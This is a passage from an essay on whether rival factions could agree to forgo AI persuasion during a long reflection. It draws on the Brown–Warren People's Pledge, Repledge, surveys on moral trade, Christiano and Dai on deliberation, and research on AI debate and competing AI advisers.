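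A restraint agreement that bound only sympathisers would probably have the same effect. Settlers who wanted to help would give their money and computing power to the faction's leaders, who would then control more of what Conservers heard. That might make the messages more honest, because the leaders would have a reputation to protect, but it would also give them more power over their own side.

The pledge kept some information out of the ads as well. Warren's unsubstantiated claims of Cherokee heritage dominated the news for more than a month in the spring, but by August nobody had made an ad about them. Dave Carney, a Republican strategist, told Bierman that conservative groups "would have pulverized her" over the claims. Brown escaped ads that tied him to Wall Street. Voters could still read about both subjects in the news, so the pledge seems to have reduced repetition more than access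 to the facts. In *The People's Pledge Gimmick* (2015), the Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group, argues that political advertising increases voters' knowledge and interest, and that the pledge silenced everyone except the candidates.

### Who refused to sign

Brown and Warren signed because each thought it was in their interest. Warren's side feared early attacks, before she had introduced herself to voters, and Brown's side feared the left-leaning groups that had made Warren's election their top priority. Analysts told Bierman that few other races had candidates who were so evenly matched in the polls and had enough money to do without outside help.

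The pledge did less well in later races. In Massachusetts's 2013 Senate election, the Democrat Ed Markey called for a new pledge and the Republican Gabriel Gomez declined. GBH (2013), a Boston broadcaster, opened its story by remarking that Brown might have lost his seat because he signed. *Mass. Senate race* (2013), in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that outside groups then spent heavily on the race.

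When Brown ran for the Senate in New Hampshire in 2014, he rejected the kind of pledge he had championed two years earlier, according to Public Citizen's *Secret, Outside Money Will Dominate NH Senate Contest* (2014). He knew such a pledge could work, so the most likely explanation is that he expected outside money to help him more in New Hampshire than it had in Massachusetts, where groups had spent nearly twice as much against him as against Warren. A Democratic official had told Bierman in 2012 that, nationally, Republican groups were spending about three times as much on Senate races as Democratic ones.

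Common Dreams (2014), citing a Public Citizen study, reported that the number of candidates proposing a pledge rose dramatically in 2014. But a pledge is easy to propose, and a rival who refuses looks bad, so a candidate who expects to lose the advertising war can gain from proposing one even if nobody signs. If the Settlers offered the Conservers a restraint agreement, the Conservers would have to consider whether the Settlers wanted an agreement or a refusal they could publicise.

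Maura Healey and Warren Tolman, rivals for the Democratic nomination for attorney general of Massachusetts, did sign an agreement in 2014, with stricter terms. Each agreed to pay 100 percent of the cost of any outside ad that helped them. The agreement also covered direct mail, GBH (2014) reported. A full penalty removes the financial gain that remained under the 2012 version, at least if a dollar spent by the outside group helps the candidate no more than a dollar of the candidate's own.

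The idea returned in the 2026 Democratic primaries. In March, Brad Lander, who was challenging Congressman Dan Goldman in New York, signed a People's Pledge and asked Goldman to do the same. The American Prospect (2026) describes penalties of 50 percent for ads from registered political committees and 75 percent for ads from "dark money" super PACs. The higher rate discourages groups from hiding their donors. A restraint agreement could likewise set a higher penalty when a sender hides that a message came from an AI or who the AI was working for.

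### Repledge and other markets for moral trade

Repledge, the website that planned to cancel out opposing political donations, stopped the first time for the reason Ord suspected. Its founder, the law professor Eric Zolt, had asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) whether the plan was legal. The commission has six members and needs four votes to give an opinion. The FEC's *Certification* (2012), its record of the May 10 meeting, lists votes on two draft answers. Three commissioners supported the first and opposed the second, and the other three did the reverse, so the commission gave no answer.

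Zolt asked again in 2015, and this time the commission approved the plan. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015) describes how it would work for the 2016 presidential election. Over one or two weeks, members would pledge money to their candidate and name a charity. If they pledged $1,000 to one candidate and $700 to the other, $1,400 would go to the charities and the remaining $300 to the first candidate. Repledge would then tell its members, the charities and the campaigns how much money had gone to each recipient, so they could check the matching. The commission didn't regard this as an attempt to influence the election, as long as Repledge treated both candidates identically.

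Pledges would have been easy to verify because a payment company would place a hold on each member's credit card, and members couldn't withdraw a pledge. Neither side would have to trust the other to pay, but each would have to trust that the other's members would otherwise have given the money to their candidate. Suppose a supporter of the second candidate already planned to give $100 to Oxfam. She could pledge it to her candidate and name Oxfam as her charity. Her side's total would rise to $800, and the first candidate would get $200 instead of $300. Oxfam would still get its $100, so she would have taken $100 from her opponent at no cost to herself or her cause.

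Repledge had permission to operate but never ran. According to Pelc's *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the founder put the cost of running it in 2012 at $2 million, mostly for a system to handle credit cards, and he couldn't raise the money. Its failure is therefore very little evidence about whether rivals want to make such deals, because nobody had a chance to.

In the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections, websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair ran an earlier kind of market, where thousands of people could post offers. They matched supporters of the Democratic candidate with supporters of smaller candidates. As Ord explains, an Al Gore supporter in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader in exchange for a Nader supporter in a swing state voting for Gore. Several sites closed because their owners feared prosecution, and a federal appeals court did not rule until 2007 that honest vote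 swaps without payment were legal. These swaps were easier to arrange than a restraint agreement, since both voters preferred Gore to George W. Bush.

### What people think of moral trade

Krzysztof Pelc, a political scientist at Oxford, ran two survey experiments with American participants in 2024 to test whether people would accept such deals. His paper is still an early draft.

In the first study, 2,244 people imagined that they had $100 to give to a political cause and that a stranger planned to give $100 to the opposing one. In the scenario, a friend suggested that both give the money to a charity they liked instead, such as a children's hospital. When the causes were the Democrats and Republicans, 86.2 percent accepted, compared with 73 percent when the causes were for and against abortion rights.

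The second experiment used harder conditions. Pelc surveyed 2,139 self-described Democrats and Republicans, excluding independents, in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, and replaced the children's hospital with public parks. About 83 percent still accepted.

These figures are high, but the money was hypothetical. Many respondents may also prefer a hospital to a political party, in which case they give up nothing by agreeing to the deal. People who actually donate to parties would probably be harder to persuade. Pelc found that 78 percent of strong partisans were willing, compared with 88 percent of moderate ones.

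Pelc's own model doesn't explain that gap. In the model, a Democrat gains γ for each dollar given to her party, loses γ for each dollar given to the Republicans, and gains α for each dollar given to the shared cause. If she and a Republican donor each give $100 to their parties, she ends up with 100γ − 100γ = 0. If both redirect their money, she gets 200α, so she prefers the deal however partisan she is. Partisanship only makes cheating more attractive, because if she gives to her party while the Republican redirects, she gets 100γ + 100α, which is more than 200α whenever γ > α.

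If strong partisans trusted the other side and thought both parties equally effective, they should have accepted the deal as readily as moderates did. They may have doubted one of these things, or they may dislike making any deal with opponents.

The reasons people gave point mostly to trust. In the first experiment, Pelc asked for their main concern about the deal.

| Main concern | Party donations | Abortion donations |
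|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| People shouldn't make deals based on political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| Their own side's organizations are more effective | 12% | 14% |
| The deal would betray their beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

The share of people who saw the deal as a betrayal was three times as high for abortion as for party politics. Conservers who think ruining an untouched planet is a grave wrong are probably more like abortion campaigners than like ordinary party donors, so their leaders should expect to hear more often that a deal is a betrayal.

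Leaders should also be careful how they present a deal. Before asking the question, Pelc told half the participants how members of Congress trade votes on each other's bills. He expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made people less willing to make such a trade. The effect was stronger among people who mostly judged acts by rules and duties, and disappeared among those who mostly judged them by results. A Conserver leader who defended the restraint agreement as ordinary political bargaining might therefore lose the members who care most about principle.

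Pelc also tested whether a successful trade made people like their opponents more. The effect was positive but too small to distinguish from chance. The factions shouldn't count on an agreement to make them friendlier, though the study is a weak test of this because participants only imagined a deal with a stranger.

He points out that two people who swap raspberries for blueberries benefit from having different tastes, whereas moral traders would each be happier if the other came to share their beliefs. This applies especially to agreements not to persuade. The Settlers might gain from the agreement every year and still prefer that every Conserver become a Settler, so the temptation to persuade never goes away.

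He also thinks polarisation makes trade harder, because opponents have fewer causes in common as more issues line up with party loyalty. The factions need a shared use for the resources they save, and that could become harder to find the longer they quarrel.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Persuasion covered | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Warren, 2012 | Outside television, radio and online ads | 50% of the ad's cost | Both signed, Brown paid twice, and outside ads nearly stopped |
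| Markey and Gomez, 2013 | Outside ads | None agreed | Gomez declined, and outside money poured in |
| Brown in New Hampshire, 2014 | Outside ads | None agreed | Brown declined |
| Healey and Tolman, 2014 | Outside ads, including mail | 100% of the ad's cost | Both signed |
| Lander and Goldman, 2026 | Outside ads | 50% or 75% of the ad's cost | Lander signed and challenged Goldman to follow |
| Repledge, 2012 and 2016 | Members' own donations to presidential candidates | None needed, because members couldn't withdraw | Never opened |

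The 2012 race somewhat supports the idea that restraint works better where breaches are easy to see. Groups mostly gave up television and online ads, which anyone could notice, but kept using mail and telephone calls, which are harder to track. However, the pledge banned the visible methods and permitted the others, so groups may have kept sending mail because it was allowed.

Automatic penalties probably helped too. Brown and Warren had agreed on the amount, the deadline and who would choose the charity before any breach, which left little to argue about afterward. The sums were small, however, and nobody knows whether Brown would have paid $5 million as promptly as he paid $34,545. Some groups also seem to have been watching one another. The League of Conservation Voters, which had spent about $2 million against Brown before the pledge, told Bierman that it did not intend to break the agreement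 but that "the floodgates may open up on the other side." Neither the US Chamber of Commerce nor the groups founded by the Republican strategist Karl Rove had promised anything.

The evidence about evenly matched rivals is more about whether they sign an agreement than whether they keep it. Brown signed when outside money was hurting him and refused to sign when it probably would have helped him. Dooling reports that Brown led in fundraising early on but that by October 11 Warren was $7 million ahead, and the pledge still appeared to be holding. Brown seems to have stayed in the agreement because he had promised publicly, even after it stopped favoring him, at least for the last few weeks.

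These cases show that such an agreement is possible, but not which feature made it work. In the 2012 pledge, breaches were visible, penalties were automatic and the rivals were evenly matched, and it is the only pact whose course is well documented. Candidates sign only when they expect to gain, so the pledges that exist are the ones most likely to last. Supporters of the 2012 pledge produced much of the evidence that it worked. All the cases come from American elections, which end within months, whereas two factions might have to restrain themselves for generations.

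### How AI persuasion differs from advertising

Brown's campaign could find television ads and calculate half their cost because the ads were public and had a price. AI persuasion may have neither feature, since a Settler AI would talk to Conservers one at a time, and the computing might cost so little that half of it would be a trivial fine. The factions would do better to base the penalty on the number of people contacted. For example, the Settlers could lose a fixed share of the stars for every thousand registered Conservers their side's AI approached, however little the messages cost. That would also increase the reward for faking a breach, so the inspectors would need good evidence of where the messages came from.

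Advertisers also depend on television and radio stations, so Brown and Warren could ask those stations to refuse outside ads. The closest equivalents for AI are the companies that supply models and those that run messaging services. Both could refuse to carry a campaign, but a sympathiser with an open model needs a messaging service and not a model company.

The pledge allowed the candidates to keep persuading, and voters knew whose ads they were watching. Under a restraint agreement, the factions themselves would have to stop, which is a much larger concession. No pledge required Brown and Warren to take their own ads off the air, so it is unknown whether they would have agreed. Their campaigns were raising near-record sums and had little reason to do so.

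## What restraint implies for a long reflection

The People's Pledge had to last less than a year, but a long reflection could last for centuries. Its purpose is for people to examine their values and perhaps change them. If the Conservers and Settlers promise not to use AI persuasion on each other during that time, they might protect the reflection from a contest for converts or remove one of the things that make reflection work.

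### Deliberation and competition

Paul Christiano's 2021 suggestion about persuasion agreements was part of a broader argument for separating deliberation from competition. Deliberation included thinking about what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements. Competition included making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. He worried that competition pushes people to become whoever can win a fight and to adopt whichever ideas spread best, instead of becoming who they want to be and holding views they really believe.

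One way to protect deliberation is to pause competition until people have finished deliberating. Christiano thought this would be very difficult, because the pause would have to cover any economic development that could give someone an advantage later. He preferred to let competition and deliberation continue at the same time. AI systems would earn money for their owners and keep them safe while the owners deliberated. Once the owners knew what they wanted, the AI systems would use the influence they had gained to pursue it. The Conservers' AI could compete with the Settlers' AI for fifty years without any member of either faction having to become more competitive.

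This only works if the AI systems do what their owners intend, and even then Christiano doubted it would work for persuasion, which is part of both deliberation and competition. People need to talk to each other to reconcile their wishes, learn from experiences they haven't had, and hear the case for a view from someone who takes it seriously. But in the same conversations they can leave things out, mislead each other or play on each other's fears. A Settler who tells a Conserver why he wants to live near another star is helping her think, and he may also be trying to win her share of influence. An AI that protected her by blocking the conversation would also stop her from learning from it.

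The possibility of manipulation does harm even before any manipulation happens. Christiano pointed out that this possibility gives each side an incentive to become smarter faster than the other, which might mean handing decisions to AI systems it doesn't yet trust. A restraint agreement would weaken that incentive, so people could think at the pace they preferred.

### Separation, limits and reunion

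Christiano suggested three responses, none of which completely solves the problem. One is for the factions to deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time. They could still trade, but they couldn't really learn from each other, so the Conservers might spend a century building on an argument that any Settler could have quickly refuted.

The factions could also agree to avoid some kinds of manipulation. Manipulation is hard to define and detect, and Christiano also expected limits on persuasion to hurt some people more than others, such as those with a lot of money for advertising or those whose views sound best in a shouting match. He thought these people might use their advantage before the limits took effect. Negotiations over restraint might therefore start the campaign they were supposed to prevent, unless the factions suspended campaigning first.

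Factions that had separated would eventually have to meet again, and neither would know whether the other had become hostile in the meantime. Christiano suggested that they could share detailed records of what had happened to them or each join a new community whose origins both sides trusted, though he called these approaches exotic. A hostile faction would have good reason to falsify its records, so the factions would need to start keeping tamper-evident ones before they separated. Joining a new community would change people's views, and its designers could influence how.

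Small groups whose members trusted each other could still deliberate well. But as one reader of Christiano's proposal pointed out, they couldn't share their insights with the rest of the world, because outsiders wouldn't know whether the groups were deliberating in good faith.

### Whether isolated groups would go wrong

Christiano was also uneasy about removing competition, because it corrects some mistakes. He imagined a person who never bothers to think about what to do with her resources, a community whose bad reasoning habits lead it to insane conclusions, and someone so careless that he eventually builds a dangerous AI or drives himself mad. They would normally lose influence to people who did better. If competition no longer affected deliberation, they would keep their influence and might use it for projects that nobody really likes.

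Wei Dai thought the problem might be much worse. He traced today's standards of reasoning to the European Enlightenment and thought they spread largely through conquest, or because other societies wanted to avoid conquest or match European living standards. Without this pressure, standards might drift the way fashions do, since people express beliefs partly to show which group they belong to. New technology can also change standards, as he thought cable news and social media had. He asked why people would think carefully at all if AI took over the competition for status, careers and allies that motivates much of human thought and speech.

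Dai estimated that bad deliberation could easily reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guessed the loss at about 10 percent from easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 percent from hard ones. He thought competition might halve the easy failures but would do little about most of the hard ones. Both men gave these figures as impressions in an online discussion and didn't derive them from a model. On Christiano's figures, removing competitive pressure entirely would reduce the future's value by about 5 percent. Dai's estimate allows for a much larger loss, although he didn't say how much of it competition would prevent.

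They disagreed mainly about whether people recover from bad ideas. Dai described people close to him who were sure the 2020 US presidential election had been stolen, and he couldn't talk them out of it. Christiano saw little evidence of widespread permanent backsliding, and thought that violence and insecure property were essential in many cases where societies had gone backwards. He was more worried about people locking in a mistaken view, and was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI could make possible. For example, a Conserver might instruct her AI to block every argument for settlement for the rest of her life.

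Dai's argument is a good reason to avoid complete separation but a weaker reason to allow AI persuasion. In his account, societies with poor standards of reasoning lost wars or fell behind in living standards, which gave other people a practical reason to adopt better standards. A contest for converts rewards the faction with the more persuasive AI, whether or not its members reason well. The Conservers and Settlers could give up that contest and still compete to run healthier cities or make better scientific predictions. Christiano similarly said he would much rather see states compete to be great places to live than fight wars.

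### If reflection would lead to the same values

How much the factions lose through restraint also depends on what their members would conclude after careful reflection. Suppose every Conserver and Settler would eventually reach the same view about the stars. A Settler who convinces a Conserver with sound arguments may then just be helping her reach that view sooner, and a ban on his AI would delay them both. If reflection would leave the two sides as far apart as they are now, each conversion mostly moves influence from one faction to the other, and the factions together lose little by giving up AI persuasion.

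Even if the factions' values would converge, delaying their agreement through restraint would cause a large loss only if someone allocated the stars before they had agreed. In the same discussion, Christiano estimated that each year's delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of the value at stake. If the factions would agree within 20 years with AI persuasion and within 200 without it, the extra 180 years would lose less than one part in five million.

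Persuasion would also have to favor the better view, and the contest model gives a rough idea of how strongly. If both factions would eventually agree, both should want influence to go to whichever of them is right. Suppose the faction that is right has better arguments, which make its campaign twice as effective as its rival's. It wins two thirds of the influence, but each faction spends 22.2 on the contest. On reflection, even the faction that was wrong would value the result at 66.7 minus 22.2, or 44.5, which is less than the 50 that restraint guarantees. The contest is better only if the advantage of being right exceeds 2.41 to 1, the same ratio above which a stronger faction would refuse to sign.

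This calculation assumes that nobody would change their mind without a campaign, which understates the case for restraint. It also ignores anything people might learn from the losing side, which understates the case for persuasion. Still, being right seems unlikely to give a side a 2.41 to 1 advantage, given that AI systems won votes for both Harris and Trump.

In Forethought's essay on compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that values probably won't converge. They think present agreement is weak evidence of convergence, because people with different values agree on things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of these, people will have to decide what they want them for. People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.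 Finally, people haven't reflected very much so far, and their values may move much further apart if they reflect for longer.

Their main argument covers two possibilities about morality. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, the truth may seem so strange that people will avoid learning it, or won't want to act on it once they have learned it. If there are no such facts, people with different starting points have no reason to reach exactly the same moral views. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

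A partial conversion might even make the factions worse off. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who worship different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist, because they want incompatible versions of the same activity. Similarly, suppose the Settlers convince the Conservers that inhabited planets are valuable, but the Conservers come to want only small farming villages on them. Both factions would then want the habitable planets, and the old trade, in which the Settlers took those and the Conservers took the beautiful regions, would no longer work.

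One reply to this pessimism is that the Conservers and Settlers have to agree only about what to do with other star systems, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people will agree closely enough to achieve nearly the best possible future. Some of the factions' disagreement is factual, as with the Conserver who wants to protect microbes, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that advanced AI should help people resolve factual disputes and errors in reasoning. The example of the two walkers also assumes that they don't talk on the way. People who keep arguing with each other are more likely to reach the same view, though their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

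Moorhouse and MacAskill also think people should act mostly as if values would converge, because they could do more good if that were true. They imagine someone with a billionth of the world's power who multiplies it a hundredfold. If values don't converge, this raises the value of the future, by that person's standards, to only about a millionth of what it would be if they had all the power. If values do converge, the same person could probably do more good by working on problems everyone shares, such as preventing extinction.

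The argument is about personal power-seeking, but it also applies to a contest for converts, since recruiting people to one's present values is a way of seeking power. It doesn't count against honest debate, which would be especially valuable if people's values would converge. The factions can therefore give up AI persuasion campaigns without knowing whether their values will converge, as long as the agreement lets members hear arguments when they ask for them.

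### Letting advisers compete

The factions could also let their AI systems argue with each other in front of the person who has to decide. Christiano helped develop an early version of this idea in a 2018 paper with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei. In their version, called AI debate, two AI systems argue about a question and a human picks the winner. The three researchers hoped that honesty would be the best strategy because it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

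*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a more general case, in which several AI systems with their own goals try to influence one person's decision. Its example is a doctor who consults AI systems that each favor a different company's drugs. None of them fully shares her goals, but if every drug company has its own system, the biases cancel out and the average of the systems' goals matches hers.

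The general condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' goals comes close to the person's own. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and U_i(a, y) is how much adviser i values the result if she takes action a when the facts are y. Her own utility is u(a, y). There must be weights w_i, which are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant c such that

|Σ w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the facts. Under further assumptions, competition then leaves her at most 2ε worse off than a single adviser who fully shared her goals. The proof relies on the fact that, in equilibrium, no adviser could gain by switching to the advice that would be best for her. If switching doesn't help any of them, it doesn't help their weighted average, and that average is nearly the same as her own interest.

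A Conserver who is unsure whether to change sides might come close to meeting this condition. If she cares partly about untouched planets and partly about inhabited ones, her goals lie between those of the Conservers' AI and the Settlers' AI. But suppose a quarter of what she cares about is the welfare of digital minds, which neither AI values. Then ε could be as high as 0.125, and the guarantee would still hold if she lost up to a quarter of the whole scale. Adding an adviser that values the welfare of digital minds would fix this, so the factions shouldn't limit her to their own two AIs.

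The advisers also have to take each other into account. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer about a defendant who is guilty with a probability of two thirds. The lawyers' goals add up exactly to the judge's, and the judge acquits when the evidence is evenly balanced. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor has no reason to reveal anything, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer does best by presenting half of the guilty defendants in the same way as the innocent ones, so that the judge acquits them too. If the prosecutor knew this, he would gain by revealing who was guilty. So a Conserver who hears a Settler AI in March and a Conserver AI in October might learn less if neither AI knows what the other told her than if the two had answered each other.

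Other assumptions are harder to meet. The theory assumes that the advisers all have the same information, so it doesn't show that competition would reveal a survey that only the Settlers had seen. It also assumes that the advisers commit in advance to how they will respond in any conversation, and that the person knows these rules and draws the right conclusions from what she hears. The participants in the British experiments were bad at noticing false claims, so real people fall well short of this. Dai's worry about philosophical errors that nobody can find would also apply to the judge of a debate.

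In one version of the game, the person compares the advisers first and uses only the best one. The guarantee then holds even if no adviser could have told her everything she needed to know. This would suit a Conserver who doesn't have time to question several AI systems about every issue, though she would still need a reliable way to compare them.

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of imperfect advisers can come close to a person's goals. They had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios, then created 100 imperfect copies of it by rewording its instructions. The best weighted combination of the copies had about 52 percent less error than the best single copy. A simple average did poorly, and on a similar test with film ratings it did worse than the best single copy. On opinion surveys, a weighted combination of language models matched a real person's answers better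 than the best single model did. They tested competition between advisers only in simulations, where a second adviser usually made the person significantly better off. These results support the mathematics, but they don't show that real people who listen to rival AI systems judge any better.

### Norms for a long agreement

These arguments suggest several norms that the factions could add to a ban on manipulation and uninvited contact. The norms are inferences, and nobody has tested them together.

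Equal access to good AI advisers would reduce the pressure to race ahead. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends making such advisers widely available, and guesses that society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much. It also suggests having an independent agency rate AI models on how well they help people form correct beliefs, including whether they avoid statements that are true but misleading. The message about alien microbes would score badly on that test. However, if everyone used the same adviser, any slant in it would move both factions at once, and nobody would be well placed to notice. The factions should therefore aim for advisers of equal quality from several developers.

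Disclosure is most useful for facts. If both factions published all their planetary surveys, members whose disagreement was factual could resolve it without any campaign, and competing advisers would have the same information. The factions should also disclose who runs each AI and what its instructions are. They shouldn't have to disclose their members' private discussions, because that would expose anyone who had doubts.

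A rule that members hear the other side's AI only on request works better the longer the reflection lasts. If 1 percent of the Conservers who haven't yet heard the Settlers' case ask for it each year, about 5 percent will have heard it after five years and 39 percent after fifty. But the people who never ask may be the ones whose reasoning has gone most wrong, like the community in Christiano's example. The factions could deal with this by holding a public debate every few years that members could choose whether to watch.

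A waiting period would separate persuasion from irreversible decisions. Only about a seventh of the AI's effect remained five to ten months after the British conversations, so the factions could stop all AI persuasion ten months before they allocate the stars. They would also have to give at least ten months' notice of the decision, or one side could campaign and then force an early vote. They would need an exception for new facts, such as the discovery of microbes three weeks before the vote, and a neutral body could announce those facts.

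A waiting period does less to counter lasting conversions, and each faction might campaign hard just before it began. The factions could reduce the reward for this by basing each side's share on its average membership over the previous ten years. If the two factions were equal in size and the Settlers converted a tenth of the Conservers six months before the decision, the Settlers would have 55 percent of the members on the day, but their ten-year average would be only 50.25 percent. However, sincere converts would also count for little at first.

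Members also need a right to leave their faction and take their share of influence with them. This would put some pressure on badly run groups without persuasion. But it wouldn't help someone who had never heard of an alternative, or who had used technology to make herself unable to doubt. The right to leave therefore needs something like Christiano's restrictions on binding commitments, so that no member could permanently give up the ability to change her mind. It also rewards factions for poaching members, which is another reason to use a ten-year average.

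### How the agreement could end

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, opposes a long reflection altogether. He argues that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a few specific disasters, such as nuclear war, and he thinks it would amount to world government. People would also get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could block it, and it might continue forever.

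The first part of this objection is weaker against a restraint agreement, which would ban some uses of AI and leave most of the economy and culture free to change. But the second part still applies. After a few generations, Conservers and Settlers might consider it indecent to argue with each other at all, and leaders who had never had to answer arguments from a rival's AI would have little reason to lift the ban.

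The agreement also needs something to stop people from settling the stars while everyone else is thinking. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker points out that anyone who expects a large enough reward for settling first has a selfish reason to break the reflection. The more likely people think it is that someone will break it, the less they gain by waiting, so the reflection could collapse. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could sustain it. MacAskill has similarly said that keeping debate open may require locking something in.

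The factions might need to lock in fairly little. They could make the ban on manipulation and the right to leave permanent, since people probably owe each other those anyway, and make everything else temporary. Forethought recommends explicitly temporary commitments when people don't yet know enough to decide well. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, because he believed the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began in the 1960s under interim agreements. Negotiations over permanent agreements started five years later, and these took effect four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

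With a fixed end date, cooperation tends to break down as the date approaches. By then the factions would also know which was stronger, and the stronger one might refuse to renew. They could follow Intelsat and use the date to start new negotiations, keeping the old terms in force until they agree on new ones. But this would again let either side block change, and the Conservers have less reason to end the reflection. Nobody settles other star systems while it continues, so if it never ends, the Conservers get everything they want without having to win the argument.

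The Settlers would therefore be unwise to sign unless the agreement sets an end date for the ban on settlement and a rule for what happens if the factions still disagree. The rule could give the Settlers the habitable planets and the Conservers the most beautiful regions. Choosing it before either faction knew which would be stronger would give both some protection if the reflection failed to change anyone's mind.
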